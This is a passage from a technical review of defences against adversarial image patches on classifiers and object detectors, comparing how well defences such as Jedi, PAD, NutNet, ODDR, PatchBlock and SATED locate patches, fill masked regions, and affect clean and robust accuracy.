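The IoU penalizes a mask both for leaving part of the patch exposed and for covering part of the scene, so masks with almost the same IoU can have very different effects. The table gives four possible masks for a 50-pixel patch.

| Mask | Patch covered | Scene pixels covered | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-pixel square, 10 pixels off on both axes | 64% | 900 | 0.47 |
| 73-pixel square centred on the patch | 100% | 2,829 | 0.47 |
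| Exact fit, plus a stray 53-pixel square elsewhere | 100% | 2,809 | 0.47 |
| 34-pixel square inside the patch | 46% | 0 | 0.46 |

For a set of images, there are two ways to calculate an overall figure, and Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, report both. Let TP be the number of patch pixels under the mask, FP the number of scene pixels under the mask, and FN the number of exposed patch pixels. The per-image IoU is the average of the separate scores:

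(1/N) Σ TPₙ / (TPₙ + FPₙ + FNₙ)

The pooled IoU adds up the pixels from all N images before dividing:

Σ TPₙ / Σ (TPₙ + FPₙ + FNₙ)

Suppose one image has a large patch, with TP = 9,000, FP = 0 and FN = 1,000, so its IoU is 0.90. Another has a small patch, with TP = 100, FP = 300 and FN = 300, so its IoU is 0.14. Averaging the two IoUs gives 0.52, but pooling the pixel counts gives 0.85 because the large patch contributes most of the pixels. If the defence also masks much of the background in the second image, raising its FP to 19,000, the per-image average falls only to 0.45, while the pooled IoU falls to 0.31.

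Zheng and colleagues suggest that a pooled IoU lower than the per-image IoU is a sign that a defence mistakes large areas of background for patches. This is a useful clue, but counting the wrongly masked pixels would be simpler and clearer.

The IoU also depends on the size of the patch. A mask that extends 5 pixels too far on every side has an IoU of 0.44 for a 20-pixel patch and 0.83 for a 100-pixel patch, so comparisons between defences are fair only when the patches are of similar size. On images without a patch, any mask has an IoU of zero, so a tiny false mask scores the same as one that hides the main object.

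### Localisation figures for individual defences

The papers on the DBSCAN defence, ODDR and PatchBlock don't report the IoU of their final masks. The closest figure is ODDR's gain in overlap of up to 20% over DBSCAN, but this is for the cluster of flagged windows, not the square mask that ODDR builds from it. The ODDR paper also doesn't define "overlap" or say whether the gain is relative, so a 20% gain from 50% could mean 60% or 70%.

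According to the survey by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, Jedi detects 90% of patches and recovers up to 94% of successful attacks. These figures measure how often patches were found and how often the model's answer was corrected, not how closely the masks fit the patches.

*PAD* introduces a measure called Patch Localization Recall, the share of patches that are at least half covered by a mask. The table gives the results for the Faster R-CNN detector. SAC is a defence that trains a segmentation network on images containing patches.

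| Type of patch | SAC | Jedi | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localised noise (2 patches) | 100% | 9–41% | 100% |
| Printable, from the AdvYOLO attack (3 patches) | 34–38% | 29–35% | 65–86% |
| Natural-looking (6 patches) | 0–30% | 27–36% | 31–81% |

Jedi's results here are far below its reported detection rate of 90%. Much of the gap may come from the test, because the printable and natural-looking attacks put a patch on almost every visible pedestrian, including tiny figures in the distance, and a patch counts as detected only if the mask covers at least half of it.

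A mask covering the entire image would score 100% on this measure. *PAD* acknowledges this but argues that such a mask would reduce the detector's AP, so a defence needs to do well on both recall and AP. This is reasonable, but the recall figures alone don't show how much of the scene PAD removes.

### The 2025 benchmark

Zheng and colleagues provide the broadest comparison, covering 11 defences, 13 attacks and 11 object detectors. They applied 94 types of patch to photographs from INRIA and MS COCO, producing 94,000 images of 416 × 416 pixels. Their main test compared nine empirical defences against hiding attacks, which make the detector miss people. The attacks had full access to the detector but, in the main test, were not designed to evade the defences.

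The table gives the mean AP for detecting people across the 11 detectors. The last column gives the lowest AP for any attack on any detector.

| Defence | How it looks for patches | Mean AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.7% | |
| DIFFender | Diffusion model | 56.2% | 12.0% |
| Zmask | Unusually strong activations in the network | 56.7% | 6.4% |
| Jedi | Entropy | 58.9% | 19.0% |
| SAC | Segmentation network trained on patches | 60.9% | 20.6% |
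| Adyolo | Detector trained on patches | 63.1% | 26.6% |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | Gradients | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| NAPGuard | Detector trained on patches, including naturalistic ones | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| PAD | Mutual information and recompression | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NutNet | Generative model that separates patches from clean image data | 76.5% | 55.8% |

Local Gradients Smoothing, the oldest of these methods and one of the simplest, did better than five newer ones. Its result is encouraging for defences that rely on simple local statistics, but Jedi's result is much less encouraging.

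NutNet has the highest mean, but it leads PAD and NAPGuard by less than one percentage point. NAPGuard had the highest mean AP on five of the 11 detectors, NutNet on four and PAD on two. On YOLOv7, NutNet lowered the mean AP from 65.1% without a defence to 63.7%. NutNet's advantage is clearer in its worst result, which is about nine points better than NAPGuard's, and in its attack success rate, which is the lowest of all the defences. NutNet is also fast, whereas PAD takes about 30 seconds per image.

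NAPGuard located patches far more accurately than any other defence, while NutNet's localisation was only average. Zheng and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge defences by the AP of the attacked objects instead of by how well they detect patches. They say AP agrees closely with defence performance, but this is nearly true by definition, because AP and the attack success rate both come from the detector's final output. The finding that localisation agrees less well with that output is more informative.

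### Why a closer mask may not protect better

The results for individual attacks show how localisation and protection differ. Each table cell gives the pooled IoU, followed by the percentage points the defence added to AP. T-SEA is an attack designed to transfer between detectors, TC-EGA creates an adversarial texture, and DM-NAP makes naturalistic patches with a diffusion model.

| Attack | Undefended AP | NAPGuard | PAD | NutNet |
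|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.6% | 77.2%, +42.6 | 23.9%, +37.0 | 18.1%, +31.5 |
| TC-EGA | 44.4% | 49.2%, +23.8 | 21.4%, +28.4 | 43.8%, +35.8 |
| AdvYOLO | 33.9% | 65.2%, +40.5 | 21.4%, +34.5 | 20.8%, +38.4 |
| Naturalistic patch of Hu and colleagues | 73.5% | 10.6%, +7.8 | 25.5%, +9.7 | 38.9%, +7.0 |
| DM-NAP | 71.2% | 35.0%, +2.8 | 18.6%, +13.4 | 13.0%, +10.1 |

Against AdvYOLO, NAPGuard's IoU is about three times NutNet's, but it raises AP by only two points more. Against DM-NAP, NAPGuard's IoU is again much higher, but NutNet raises AP by over three times as many points. Localisation still matters, since NAPGuard is clearly better than NutNet against T-SEA, and in the four cases where SAC or Adyolo scored an IoU below 5%, they never raised AP by more than two points. However, those four cases all involved naturalistic patches, where there was less AP to recover.

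One reason for the mismatch is that a partly covered patch often stops working. *Jujutsu* reports that masking 75% of the suspected features changed the attacker's chosen label in over 99.9% of attacked images. Once a mask covers that much, a tighter fit may add little. That experiment used classifiers, though, and changing the attacker's label may not restore the correct one.

Wrongly masking 1,000 pixels of sky lowers the IoU as much as wrongly masking 1,000 pixels of a pedestrian, but only the second is likely to hurt a person detector. PAD's IoU of 21.4% against AdvYOLO could come from masks that cover every patch completely but are almost five times as large as the patch. Such masks could still let the detector find most people.

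NutNet's IoU against AdvYOLO is almost identical to PAD's, but its masks probably look different. NutNet's pooled IoU over the whole benchmark is higher than its per-image IoU, whereas PAD's is lower, which suggests that NutNet is less likely to cover large areas of background. NutNet's IoU of 20.8% means that it covered between 21% and 100% of the patch pixels. If the figure is near the lower end, covering a small part of a patch is often enough to disable it.

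A defence can also disrupt a patch without masking it. Jedi had a Patch Localization Recall of only 9% on a 75-pixel noise patch, yet it raised Faster R-CNN's AP from 52.5% to 94.2%. In a separate test on photographs of printed patches, *PAD* found that Jedi failed to locate the patches and attributed the drop in successful attacks to the autoencoder resizing the image. Resizing may also explain the result with the noise patch.

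The benchmark compares complete defences that differ in many ways, so we can't tell from it how much each of these explanations contributes. A more direct experiment would start with the exact mask, shift or resize it by known amounts, fill the masked area the same way each time and measure AP. Reporting the share of the patch covered and the share of the scene removed separately would be more useful than combining them into a single IoU.

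### Patch size, number and appearance

Zheng and colleagues found that with larger patches, the defences located the patch more accurately but the detector's AP was lower. IoU is higher partly because an error of a few pixels at the edge is a smaller share of a large patch's area. A larger patch is likely to be a stronger attack and to cover more of the person, and even a perfect mask can't restore what the patch covers.

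In a separate test with T-SEA patches, Zheng and colleagues increased the number of patches from one to three. On YOLOv3, AP fell by five to six points with Jedi, Local Gradients Smoothing, PAD and NutNet. It also fell by five points with no defence, so there is little sign that the extra patches made these defences less effective. The two certified defences in the benchmark, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, reached about 68% to 69% AP on YOLOv3 with one or two patches, compared with over 80% for PAD and NutNet. The certified defences have no result for three patches.

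The defences added little AP against the two kinds of naturalistic patch in the earlier table, but these patches were weak attacks that left the undefended AP above 70%. With five of the six defences, the final AP was higher against both naturalistic patches than against any of the other three attacks.

Earlier work attributed the difficulty of finding naturalistic patches to their high-frequency content, the fine detail that changes quickly between pixels. Zheng and colleagues found that naturalistic and ordinary patches differ little in this kind of detail. Using a standard measure of distance between sets of images, they found that the ordinary patches resembled each other, while the naturalistic ones were further away. They concluded that defences fail on naturalistic patches because these come from a different distribution than the patches the defences were designed for.

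Retraining supports this explanation for defences that learn from examples. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard on their dataset, the average AP rose by 15.1 points across seven attacks, two of which were absent from the training data. SAC's masks also covered the patches more completely. Much of the average gain came from SAC's AP against an unseen clothing attack, which rose from 4.2% to 71.3%. For the five attacks included in training, the average gain was 9.6 points. Window-based anomaly detectors don't learn from example patches, so they can't improve through this kind of retraining, but they also don't depend on which patches a training set includes.

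### Printed patches, irregular shapes and mask filling

To test the defences outside digital images, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and took 540 photographs with a phone. They varied the distance from 3 to 9 metres, the viewing angle from −90° to 90° and the brightness over five levels. Without a defence, the patches became less effective as distance increased. The defences did worst when the patch roughly faced the camera, with AP 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. Brighter light weakened the attacks and improved the defences. With only 18 photographs per patch, the results for any particular combination of conditions are uncertain.

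Defences that worked well on digital images, such as NAPGuard and Local Gradients Smoothing, generally worked on printed patches too. PAD was an exception and did worse than many other methods. Its masks covered the patches but often covered people as well. Its outline rule may contribute, because PAD can mask a whole person when the heat map covers just over half of them.

PAD's own physical tests were more favourable, with PAD outperforming SAC and Jedi on 1,100 photographs when the detector was YOLOv8n. But the comparison left out NAPGuard, NutNet and Local Gradients Smoothing, and it used photographs in which the attacks were relatively successful, so the two sets of results are compatible.

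Irregularly shaped patches weakened some defences much more than others. Zheng and colleagues often traced this to defences that locate patches with rectangles or that were trained on too narrow a range of patches. How the mask was filled seemed to matter less, and simple methods such as painting it black were generally effective.

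## Suppressing the masked region, and the damage to clean images

Once a defence has a mask, it must change the masked pixels enough to stop the patch from working. Blanking them does this reliably but destroys any part of the scene masked by mistake, so the mask must be accurate. Keeping some of the original content does less damage when the mask is inaccurate, but may leave the patch partly effective.

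### Filling with a single colour

The simplest fill is a constant colour such as black. It removes everything under the mask, whether patch or original image, and leaves a hard-edged shape in the picture.

*Anomaly Unveiled* fills each flagged window with a value computed from its own pixels, separately for red, green and blue. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried the minimum, the mean and the maximum, and say the mean worked best, though they publish no figures for the other two. A likely reason is that a noisy window contains very dark and very bright values in every channel, so its minimum is close to black and its maximum close to white, while its mean is usually nearer to the surroundings.

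Because the windows overlap, this method can produce a coarse mosaic instead of flat squares. If the program pastes the filled windows back from left to right and top to bottom, each one covers most of the window before it. At a stride of 8, a typical window is reduced to an 8 × 8 block in the average colour of a 40 × 40 area. The masked region then keeps large areas of light and dark but no detail.

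### Damping the gradients

*Local Gradients Smoothing* darkens each pixel in a flagged block according to how sharply the image changes at that pixel. It multiplies the pixel by 1 − λg, where g is the rescaled gradient and λ sets the strength, and it caps λg at 1. If λ were 2, a pixel with g = 0.1 would keep 80% of its brightness, and a pixel with g = 0.5 or more would turn black.

This method can tolerate a loose mask, because a plain wall inside a flagged block has gradients close to zero and hardly changes. For the same reason, a patch made of broad areas of even colour would lose little more than its outlines.

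### Truncated singular value decomposition

ODDR and PatchBlock replace the region with a simplified copy of itself. They treat each colour channel as a matrix M of brightness values and factorise it by singular value decomposition (SVD):

M = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term on the right is a layer of the picture, made by multiplying a vertical profile u (a column of U) by a horizontal profile v (a column of V). The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … on the diagonal of Σ give the strength of each layer. Truncated SVD adds up the layers from strongest to weakest and stops once they reach a chosen share of the total strength.

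The table shows this for a region of 4 × 4 pixels.

| Row | Original | First two layers | First layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140, 120, 80, 60 | 130, 130, 70, 70 | 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| 2 | 120, 140, 60, 80 | 130, 130, 70, 70 | 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| 3 | 80, 60, 140, 120 | 70, 70, 130, 130 | 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| 4 | 60, 80, 120, 140 | 70, 70, 130, 130 | 100, 100, 100, 100 |

The first layer is a uniform grey of 100, with a singular value of 400. The second adds or subtracts 30 in blocks of 2 × 2 pixels and has a singular value of 120. The third adds or subtracts 10 in a fine checkerboard and has a singular value of 40. The fourth singular value is zero.

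The singular values add up to 560. The first accounts for 71% of this total and the first two for 93%, so a defence that keeps at least 85% would keep two layers. This removes the fine checkerboard but leaves the larger blocks.

In ODDR's experiments, Chattopadhyay and colleagues kept between 70% and 85%, and their tuning range extends to 90%. Robust accuracy changes little up to a certain point, as with ODDR's confidence setting. For PatchBlock, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found 85% to 90% optimal. PatchBlock simplifies each flagged window separately instead of one square per cluster.

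It is unclear what these percentages measure. The ODDR paper uses the "proportion of the singular values" as a stand-in for information, and elsewhere says the setting corresponds to the number of singular values. In the 4 × 4 example, keeping 85% of their sum means keeping two layers, while keeping 85% of their number means keeping 3.4 of the four, which would leave the picture unchanged if the program rounded to three or four. A third common definition uses the squares of the singular values. The first layer alone then reaches 91%, so the copy would be plain grey.

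The choice matters even more for a noisy patch. Suppose the mask is a 50 × 50 square of random noise spread evenly over all 256 brightness levels. Theory for large random matrices gives a rough estimate of how much of the noise's variance would survive an 80% setting: nearly 90% if the setting is based on the sum of the singular values, about 99% if it is based on their number, and only about 20% if it is based on the sum of their squares.

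The last definition would most easily explain how ODDR disarms noisy patches. If the program uses another definition, a fairly small change must be enough to stop the patches from working. Real patches are more structured than random noise, so the estimate is only a guide.

### Why a low-rank copy is gentler

If the 4 × 4 region contained no patch, filling it with black would give a mean squared error of 11,000. Filling it with the mean would reduce the error to 1,000, and keeping two SVD layers would reduce it to 100. This smaller error is the main argument for SVD in ODDR, whose masks are squares of preset size that may extend well beyond the patch. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that mean filling works well when the mask fits closely but can lose valuable information when it doesn't.

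How much SVD damages a clean region depends on the shapes in it. A vertical pole against a plain wall makes every row of the region identical, so a single layer reproduces it perfectly. A thin diagonal line of the same length needs as many layers as it has pixels, all about equally strong. Window frames and door edges should therefore be preserved better than slanting roofs or faces.

SVD also keeps the layers with the most contrast, whether they come from the patch or the scene. When a mask covers half a vivid patch and half a faintly textured wall, the strongest layers after the overall brightness mostly describe the patch. The wall keeps its general colour, but its texture is among the first details removed.

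A smooth patch could survive SVD for the same reason that innocent content does. If the 4 × 4 region were part of a patch, the two-layer copy would keep 90% of its variation around the mean. The patch would still work if the model responded to the larger blocks, but not if it responded to the fine checkerboard. A naturalistic patch that looks like a photograph of a dog should compress about as well as a real photograph, so SVD may leave a recognisable dog. Neither paper measures how much of a patch's effect survives SVD when the mask is exact. That measurement would separate this problem from errors in finding the patch.

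### Reducing the whole image without finding the patch

Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues (2023), in *DefensiveDR*, apply the reduction to the whole image without looking for the patch. They also fine-tune each classifier on reduced images, half of them clean and half patched. They tested settings from 90% to 99%, which are higher than ODDR's because the whole image is reduced.

The table gives their results for ResNet-152 and GAP patches. The network's accuracy on clean images without the defence is 81.2%.

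| Patch side | Share kept | Undefended accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy, defence on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 pixels | 95% | 39.9% | 66.5% | 78.1% |
| 41 pixels | 99% | 21.4% | 52.9% | 80.2% |
| 44 pixels | 90% | 14.6% | 46.3% | 77.8% |
| 47 pixels | 95% | 9.3% | 36.9% | 78.1% |
| 50 pixels | 95% | 4.9% | 23.9% | 78.1% |

The defence helps at every patch size, but its robust accuracy falls by more than 40 percentage points between the smallest patch and the largest. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the method is agnostic to patch size. ODDR's robust accuracy on the same network stays at about 80% at every size, which suggests that locating the patch matters more as attacks become stronger.

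Chattopadhyay and colleagues say they chose the share that worked best on patched images while lowering accuracy on clean ones by less than 2%. But the clean loss in their table is over 3 points at four of the five patch sizes, and it is 4 points for ResNet-50 with the 44-pixel patch. The best share also changes with patch size with no obvious pattern, so a defender who didn't know the size couldn't choose the right setting.

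*DefensiveDR* also tests t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a low-dimensional map. Its results are nearly the same as SVD's. However, t-SNE has no built-in way to turn points on the map back into pixels, and the paper doesn't explain how the classifier received an image.

### ODDR's ablation

To test how much SVD contributes to ODDR, Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced it with a constant fill, using the lowest, highest or average value under the mask. SVD was better by up to 15% on ImageNet. They attribute this advantage to the information SVD preserves, particularly when an earlier stage has flagged harmless windows.

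This supports the argument for a gentler fill, but "up to" describes only the largest gain. The paper doesn't report which fill the 15% gain was measured against. If it was a fill with the highest value, the gain over filling with the mean could be much smaller.

They also report that ODDR gains up to 13% over dimension reduction alone, and they credit this gain mainly to outlier detection. That figure matches the comparison for ResNet-152 and a GAP patch, where ODDR reaches 79.1% and dimension reduction alone reaches 66.2%. The gap is larger elsewhere in the same table, reaching 27 points for a Swin transformer and a LaVAN patch.

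At least one of these gaps seems too large. The ODDR paper reports 59.4% for reduction alone on ResNet-152 with a LaVAN patch, but *DefensiveDR* reports 68.3% for that network with a 38-pixel patch. In *DefensiveDR*, 59.4% is the result for ResNet-50 with a 41-pixel patch. Using 68.3% would cut ODDR's advantage from 14.7 points to 5.8.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of masking, because DefensiveDR fine-tunes its classifiers and usually keeps a larger share of the information, while ODDR uses classifiers without fine-tuning them. A direct test would use the same SVD setting and the same classifier, without fine-tuning, to compare applying SVD to the whole image with applying it only to the masked region.

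### Repainting the region

Inpainting fills the masked region with plausible content based on its surroundings. Hayes developed an early version, which *IPG* (2025) describes as inspired by digital watermark removal. He used both non-blind inpainting, which requires the patch's location, and blind inpainting, which finds the patch using a saliency map.

Inpainting gives the model a more natural image than a black square does, but it relies on the mask covering the whole patch. If a strip of the patch remains along the edge, the algorithm may treat it as part of the scene and extend its colours inwards. A generative model can also add a convincing object that was never there.

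*False Positives Matter* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of filling the masks produced by its defence, SATED. One, the Navier–Stokes method, uses equations from fluid dynamics to extend lines of equal brightness into the masked area. Another uses a diffusion model guided by a text instruction to remove the patch. The table gives mean average precision (mAP), which in these tests measures how well a detector finds people. The undefended figures are for YOLOv8n, whose results match those in the last column.

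| Patch | Undefended | Black | Navier–Stokes | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBJ | 56.7% | 89.9% | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| P1 | 68.5% | 83.8% | 79.6% | 90.6% |
| P2 | 50.9% | 79.3% | 87.1% | 92.6% |
| P3 | 51.8% | 79.6% | 84.6% | 91.8% |

Black filling provides most of the improvement in all four cases and beats Navier–Stokes in two of them. Diffusion is best in all four, beating black by 1.5 to 13.3 points. Zheng and colleagues also found black generally effective in their benchmark, but these results show that the choice of fill can make a real difference when the masks are accurate.

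*DisPatch* (2025) reverses the usual order by regenerating the image with a diffusion model before looking for adversarial regions. It then copies the new content only into the regions it flags, so wrongly flagging a clean region replaces it with an imitation instead of a blank.

### Clean accuracy with the defence on

Most images a deployed system receives will probably contain no patch, so even a small loss on clean images can matter. ODDR applies its quota of flagged windows to clean images too, so it simplifies at least one square in each clean image unless the flagged windows are too scattered to form a large enough cluster. PatchBlock has no minimum cluster size, so it alters every image in which its 1% quota amounts to at least one window.

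Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured what this costs for ODDR.

| Network | ImageNet, defence off | ImageNet, defence on | Caltech-101, defence off | Caltech-101, defence on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 81.2% | 79.8% | 94.1% | 92.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 77.3% | 90.9% | 88.9% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 73.2% | 88.6% | 87.1% |

The loss is between 1 and 2 points in every case, which is small for a method that changes nearly every image. The paper reports a test sample of 1,000 images, so a loss of 1.4 points means a net increase of 14 wrong answers. More than 14 answers may have changed, because some wrong ones could have become right.

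With ODDR, ResNet-152 is slightly more accurate on images with a 50-pixel GAP patch (80.3%) than on images with no patch. A patch can't make the image easier to classify. The difference could be chance, since an accuracy near 80% on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tuned the main settings for their reported results, so the two figures may come from different settings.

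There is less evidence about how the other window-based defences affect clean images. The clean accuracies that *Anomaly Unveiled* reports on Caltech-101 and ImageNet match the undefended accuracies, so it is unknown how much its defence reduces accuracy on clean images. Chattopadhyay and colleagues claim that PatchBlock reduces clean accuracy only minimally, but the clean accuracies in their tables are baselines without the defence.

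*Concept-Based Masking* (2025) blurs a set percentage of the pixels in each of the image regions most important to the model. Increasing the percentage or the number of regions makes the model more robust but less accurate on clean images. At the reported setting, the model's prediction stayed the same on 97.9% of clean images. The defence therefore lowers clean accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points, since it can only affect accuracy where the prediction changes.

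### False positives that accuracy misses

A defence can remove much of a scene without lowering a detector's score. For example, the detector may still find a pedestrian after the defence blanks their face and the shop window behind them. Jing and colleagues argue that such an image is unfit for many practical uses. Two of them, Jing and Wang, earlier worked on PAD, one of the defences they criticise.

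The problem is easy to overlook because most of their clean-image scores barely fell. Faster R-CNN's mAP was 97.1% without a defence, 96.6% with Jedi, and 97.0% with either PAD or NutNet. The only large drop among these three defences was with NutNet on the detector DETR, from 94.8% to 90.8%.

Jing and colleagues therefore measured the masks directly. The false-positive pixel ratio is the share of all masked pixels that lie outside the patches:

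Σ FPᵢ / Σ Pᵢ

Here FPᵢ is the number of wrongly masked pixels in image i, and Pᵢ is the total number of masked pixels. The false-positive image ratio is the share of images in which FPᵢ is more than 10% of the number of correctly masked pixels. The 10% threshold excludes small errors at the edge of a patch. The table gives the pixel ratio followed by the image ratio for three patches.

| Defence | Ivysaur | Flower | P1 |
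|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | 75.4%, 13.9% | 80.1%, 14.6% | 59.4%, 2.1% |
| PAD | 56.9%, 88.2% | 61.5%, 87.5% | 58.8%, 93.1% |
| NutNet | 69.1%, 99.7% | 63.6%, 99.7% | 89.9%, 95.1% |
| SATED | 3.7%, 4.9% | 1.4%, 1.0% | 0.5%, 1.0% |

With all three older defences, more than half of the masked pixels were outside the patch. Jedi's low image ratio doesn't show that it masked accurately, because it found at most 7% of these patches and apparently left most images unmasked. On street scenes from the CityScapes dataset, where the patches were easy to find and every defence found all of them, Jedi's image ratio was 99.8% and its pixel ratio was 80.6%.

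The pixel ratio doesn't measure how much of the image is masked. A mask of 100 pixels that misses the patch scores 100%, while a mask that covers 10,000 patch pixels and 10,000 scene pixels scores 50%. The measurements also come from patched images. On a clean image, the ratio would be 100% and the IoU would be zero for any mask, so the share of the whole image that a defence alters would be a better measure. Jedi, PAD and NutNet probably damage clean images too, since many of their errors involve ordinary parts of the scene, but this table doesn't show how much.

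Jing and colleagues blame most false positives on a lack of semantic understanding. SATED therefore gives the image and a written description of what patches are like to a multimodal language model, which can process pictures as well as text. The model lists suspicious regions and checks whether each fits its surroundings. If a region fits, as a poster in a shop window would, the model checks again whether it is a patch. A segmentation model then outlines the remaining regions, and the diffusion model repaints them.

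The extra check accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Without it, SATED's pixel ratio across four patches was 2.1% to 6.7%, already far below the ratios for Jedi, PAD and NutNet. With it, the ratio was 1.2% to 3.7%. Most of the benefit seems to come from using a large model that recognises ordinary objects, which needs much more computation than an isolation forest. The check could also leave a real patch unmasked if the patch suits its setting, such as a patterned print on a T-shirt.

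## How much accuracy returns, and how long it takes

An operator mainly needs to know how accurate the model is after every stage has run, and how long each image takes. The results below for *Anomaly Unveiled*, ODDR and PatchBlock come from the group that designed all three. In nearly every test, the defence restores most of the accuracy that the patch removes. But the papers differ in their attacks, test images and hardware, so some of their comparisons with other defences aren't very reliable.

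### Accuracy on patched photographs

In *Anomaly Unveiled*, Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained each patch on 1,000 images and tested it on others, which for ImageNet they describe as 10,000 validation images. For ODDR and PatchBlock they report 1,000 test images. The table gives the main ImageNet results, with 38-pixel patches for the first two defences. The PatchBlock paper doesn't give a patch size, and its figures here come from a laptop. The last column is the share of the lost accuracy that the defence restored:

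(robust − undefended) / (clean − undefended)

where "clean" means the model's accuracy on unpatched images with the defence off.

| Defence | Network | Attack | Clean, defence off | Undefended | Robust | Loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Anomaly Unveiled* | ResNet-50 | GAP | 78.4% | 38.8% | 67.1% | 71% |
| *Anomaly Unveiled* | ResNet-50 | LaVAN | 78.4% | 10.2% | 63.6% | 78% |
| ODDR | ResNet-50 | GAP | 78.4% | 38.8% | 75.6% | 93% |
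| ODDR | ResNet-50 | LaVAN | 78.4% | 10.2% | 70.2% | 88% |
| ODDR | ResNet-152 | GAP | 81.2% | 39.3% | 79.1% | 95% |
| PatchBlock | ResNet-50 | GAP | 79.45% | 3.0% | 68.65% | 86% |
| PatchBlock | ResNet-50 | LaVAN | 81.1% | 6.0% | 72.3% | 88% |
| PatchBlock | Vision transformer | GAP | 83.85% | 0.0% | 77.9% | 93% |

A vision transformer processes an image as a sequence of small tiles, whereas the ResNets use convolutions. PatchBlock's result on the vision transformer is the most striking in the table because the patch had reduced that network's accuracy to zero.

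The comparison between *Anomaly Unveiled* and ODDR is the fairest of the three. Both papers report results for the same 60 combinations of two datasets, two attacks, five patch sizes and three networks. The undefended accuracies are identical in all 60, so the two defences were almost certainly tested on the same patched images. ODDR's robust accuracy is higher in every combination, by 6.6 to 15.5 points and by 11.7 on average.

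Some of that lead may come from tuning. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report ODDR's results with the best values they found for its main settings, and they don't mention using separate images to choose them. If they tuned on the test images, the reported accuracies are somewhat too high. Tuning alone is unlikely to explain a consistent lead of this size, especially since they also tuned the settings in *Anomaly Unveiled* for accuracy.

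If the matching figures come from the same test images, the stated sample sizes of 10,000 and 1,000 can't both be right. PatchBlock's sample size is also doubtful, because 68.65% of 1,000 images would be 686.5 images. Its accuracies come in steps of 0.05 points, which would fit a sample of 2,000.

### Patches that change shape or position

The ODDR paper also tests its defence against two attacks that the other two papers don't include. The Generative Dynamic Patch Attack (GDPA) uses a trained generator to choose the patch's pattern and location for each image. Shape Matters builds the patch from triangles and adjusts its outline as well as its colours, so the patch doesn't have to be square.

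On ResNet-152, the irregular patches from Shape Matters cut accuracy to 15.1%, and ODDR raised it to 78.3%, 2.9 points below accuracy on clean images. This suggests that ODDR's square mask can disable an irregular patch without matching its outline.

GDPA was the weakest attack on ResNet-152, leaving it with 56.4% accuracy, but ODDR raised accuracy only to 73.1%, the lowest of its four robust accuracies on this network. A weak patch can therefore be harder to remove than a strong one, perhaps because it stands out less.

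When an attack is mild, a defence can easily cause more errors than it corrects, as two of the defences compared with ODDR did under GDPA. A Swin transformer with no defence was 69.8% accurate under this attack. Jedi lowered accuracy to 68.4% and dimension reduction of the whole image lowered it to 58.9%, while Local Gradients Smoothing raised it to 76.3% and ODDR raised it to 81.8%.

### Which differences could be chance

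With ResNet-152, ODDR's half-point advantage on patched images over clean ones is well within sampling error. If the clean figure of 79.8% and the patched figure of 80.3% came from separate samples of 1,000 images, the standard error of their difference would be

√(0.798 × 0.202 / 1,000 + 0.803 × 0.197 / 1,000) = 0.018

or 1.8 points. The gap of 0.5 points is less than a third of that. If both tests used the same 1,000 photographs, the gap is a net change of five answers. Suppose the patch changed whether 50 answers were right. By chance alone, the gains and losses would typically differ by about seven.

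But sampling error doesn't explain all the variation. In *Anomaly Unveiled*, ResNet-152's robust accuracy against GAP patches was 64.8% at 38 pixels, 70.8% at 44 and 65.8% at 50. The 6-point rise from 38 to 44 pixels compares with a standard error of about 2 points for 1,000 images, or 0.7 for 10,000. ODDR's results with LaVAN patches on ResNet-50 also go up and down, from 70.2% at 38 pixels to 77.0% at 47 and 74.1% at 50.

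The most likely reason is that each size is a separately trained patch, and some patches are easier to find than others. Adding more photographs would not remove this source of error. The researchers would need to train several patches of each size and report how much the results vary. Until they do, a difference of two or three points between defences tested on different patches is weak evidence that one is better.

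### Checking the comparison tables

In the ODDR abstract, Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that the defence raises accuracy under the GAP attack from 39.26% to 79.1%, compared with 53.86% for Local Gradients Smoothing, 60% for Jujutsu and 64.34% for Jedi. The 79.1% is for ResNet-152, but the paper's undefended figures for that network are 39.3% and 39.9%. The 39.26% is closer to the undefended average over ResNet-152, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, which is 39.27%. ODDR's average robust accuracy over those three networks is 75.8%, so the abstract may combine an average starting point with the best single result.

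It is also unclear which network the figures for competing defenses belong to. ODDR's tables assign the results for Local Gradients Smoothing and Jedi to ResNet-152, but *Anomaly Unveiled* compares the same 53.86%, 60% and 64.34% with its own ResNet-50 result, and the PatchBlock paper labels the first two as ResNet-50. The ODDR paper assigns the 66.2% for dimension reduction alone to ResNet-152, while the PatchBlock paper assigns it to ResNet-50. The original *DefensiveDR* result for ResNet-152 was 66.5%.

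If the figures for the other defenses are for ResNet-50, the comparable ODDR result is 75.6%, and its lead over Jedi shrinks from 14.8 points to 11.3. The lead is still large, so the mix-up affects its size more than the ranking.

PatchBlock's comparison with other defences is weaker. Chattopadhyay and colleagues rank its 68.65% accuracy on ResNet-50 first, ahead of 67.1% for *Anomaly Unveiled*, and conclude that PatchBlock outperforms existing defences. However, the rival figures are the same as in earlier papers, so they come from different attacks. Without a defence, ResNet-50's accuracy was 3.0% under the patch in the PatchBlock tests and 38.8% under the one in *Anomaly Unveiled*, so the two defences' scores are not directly comparable.

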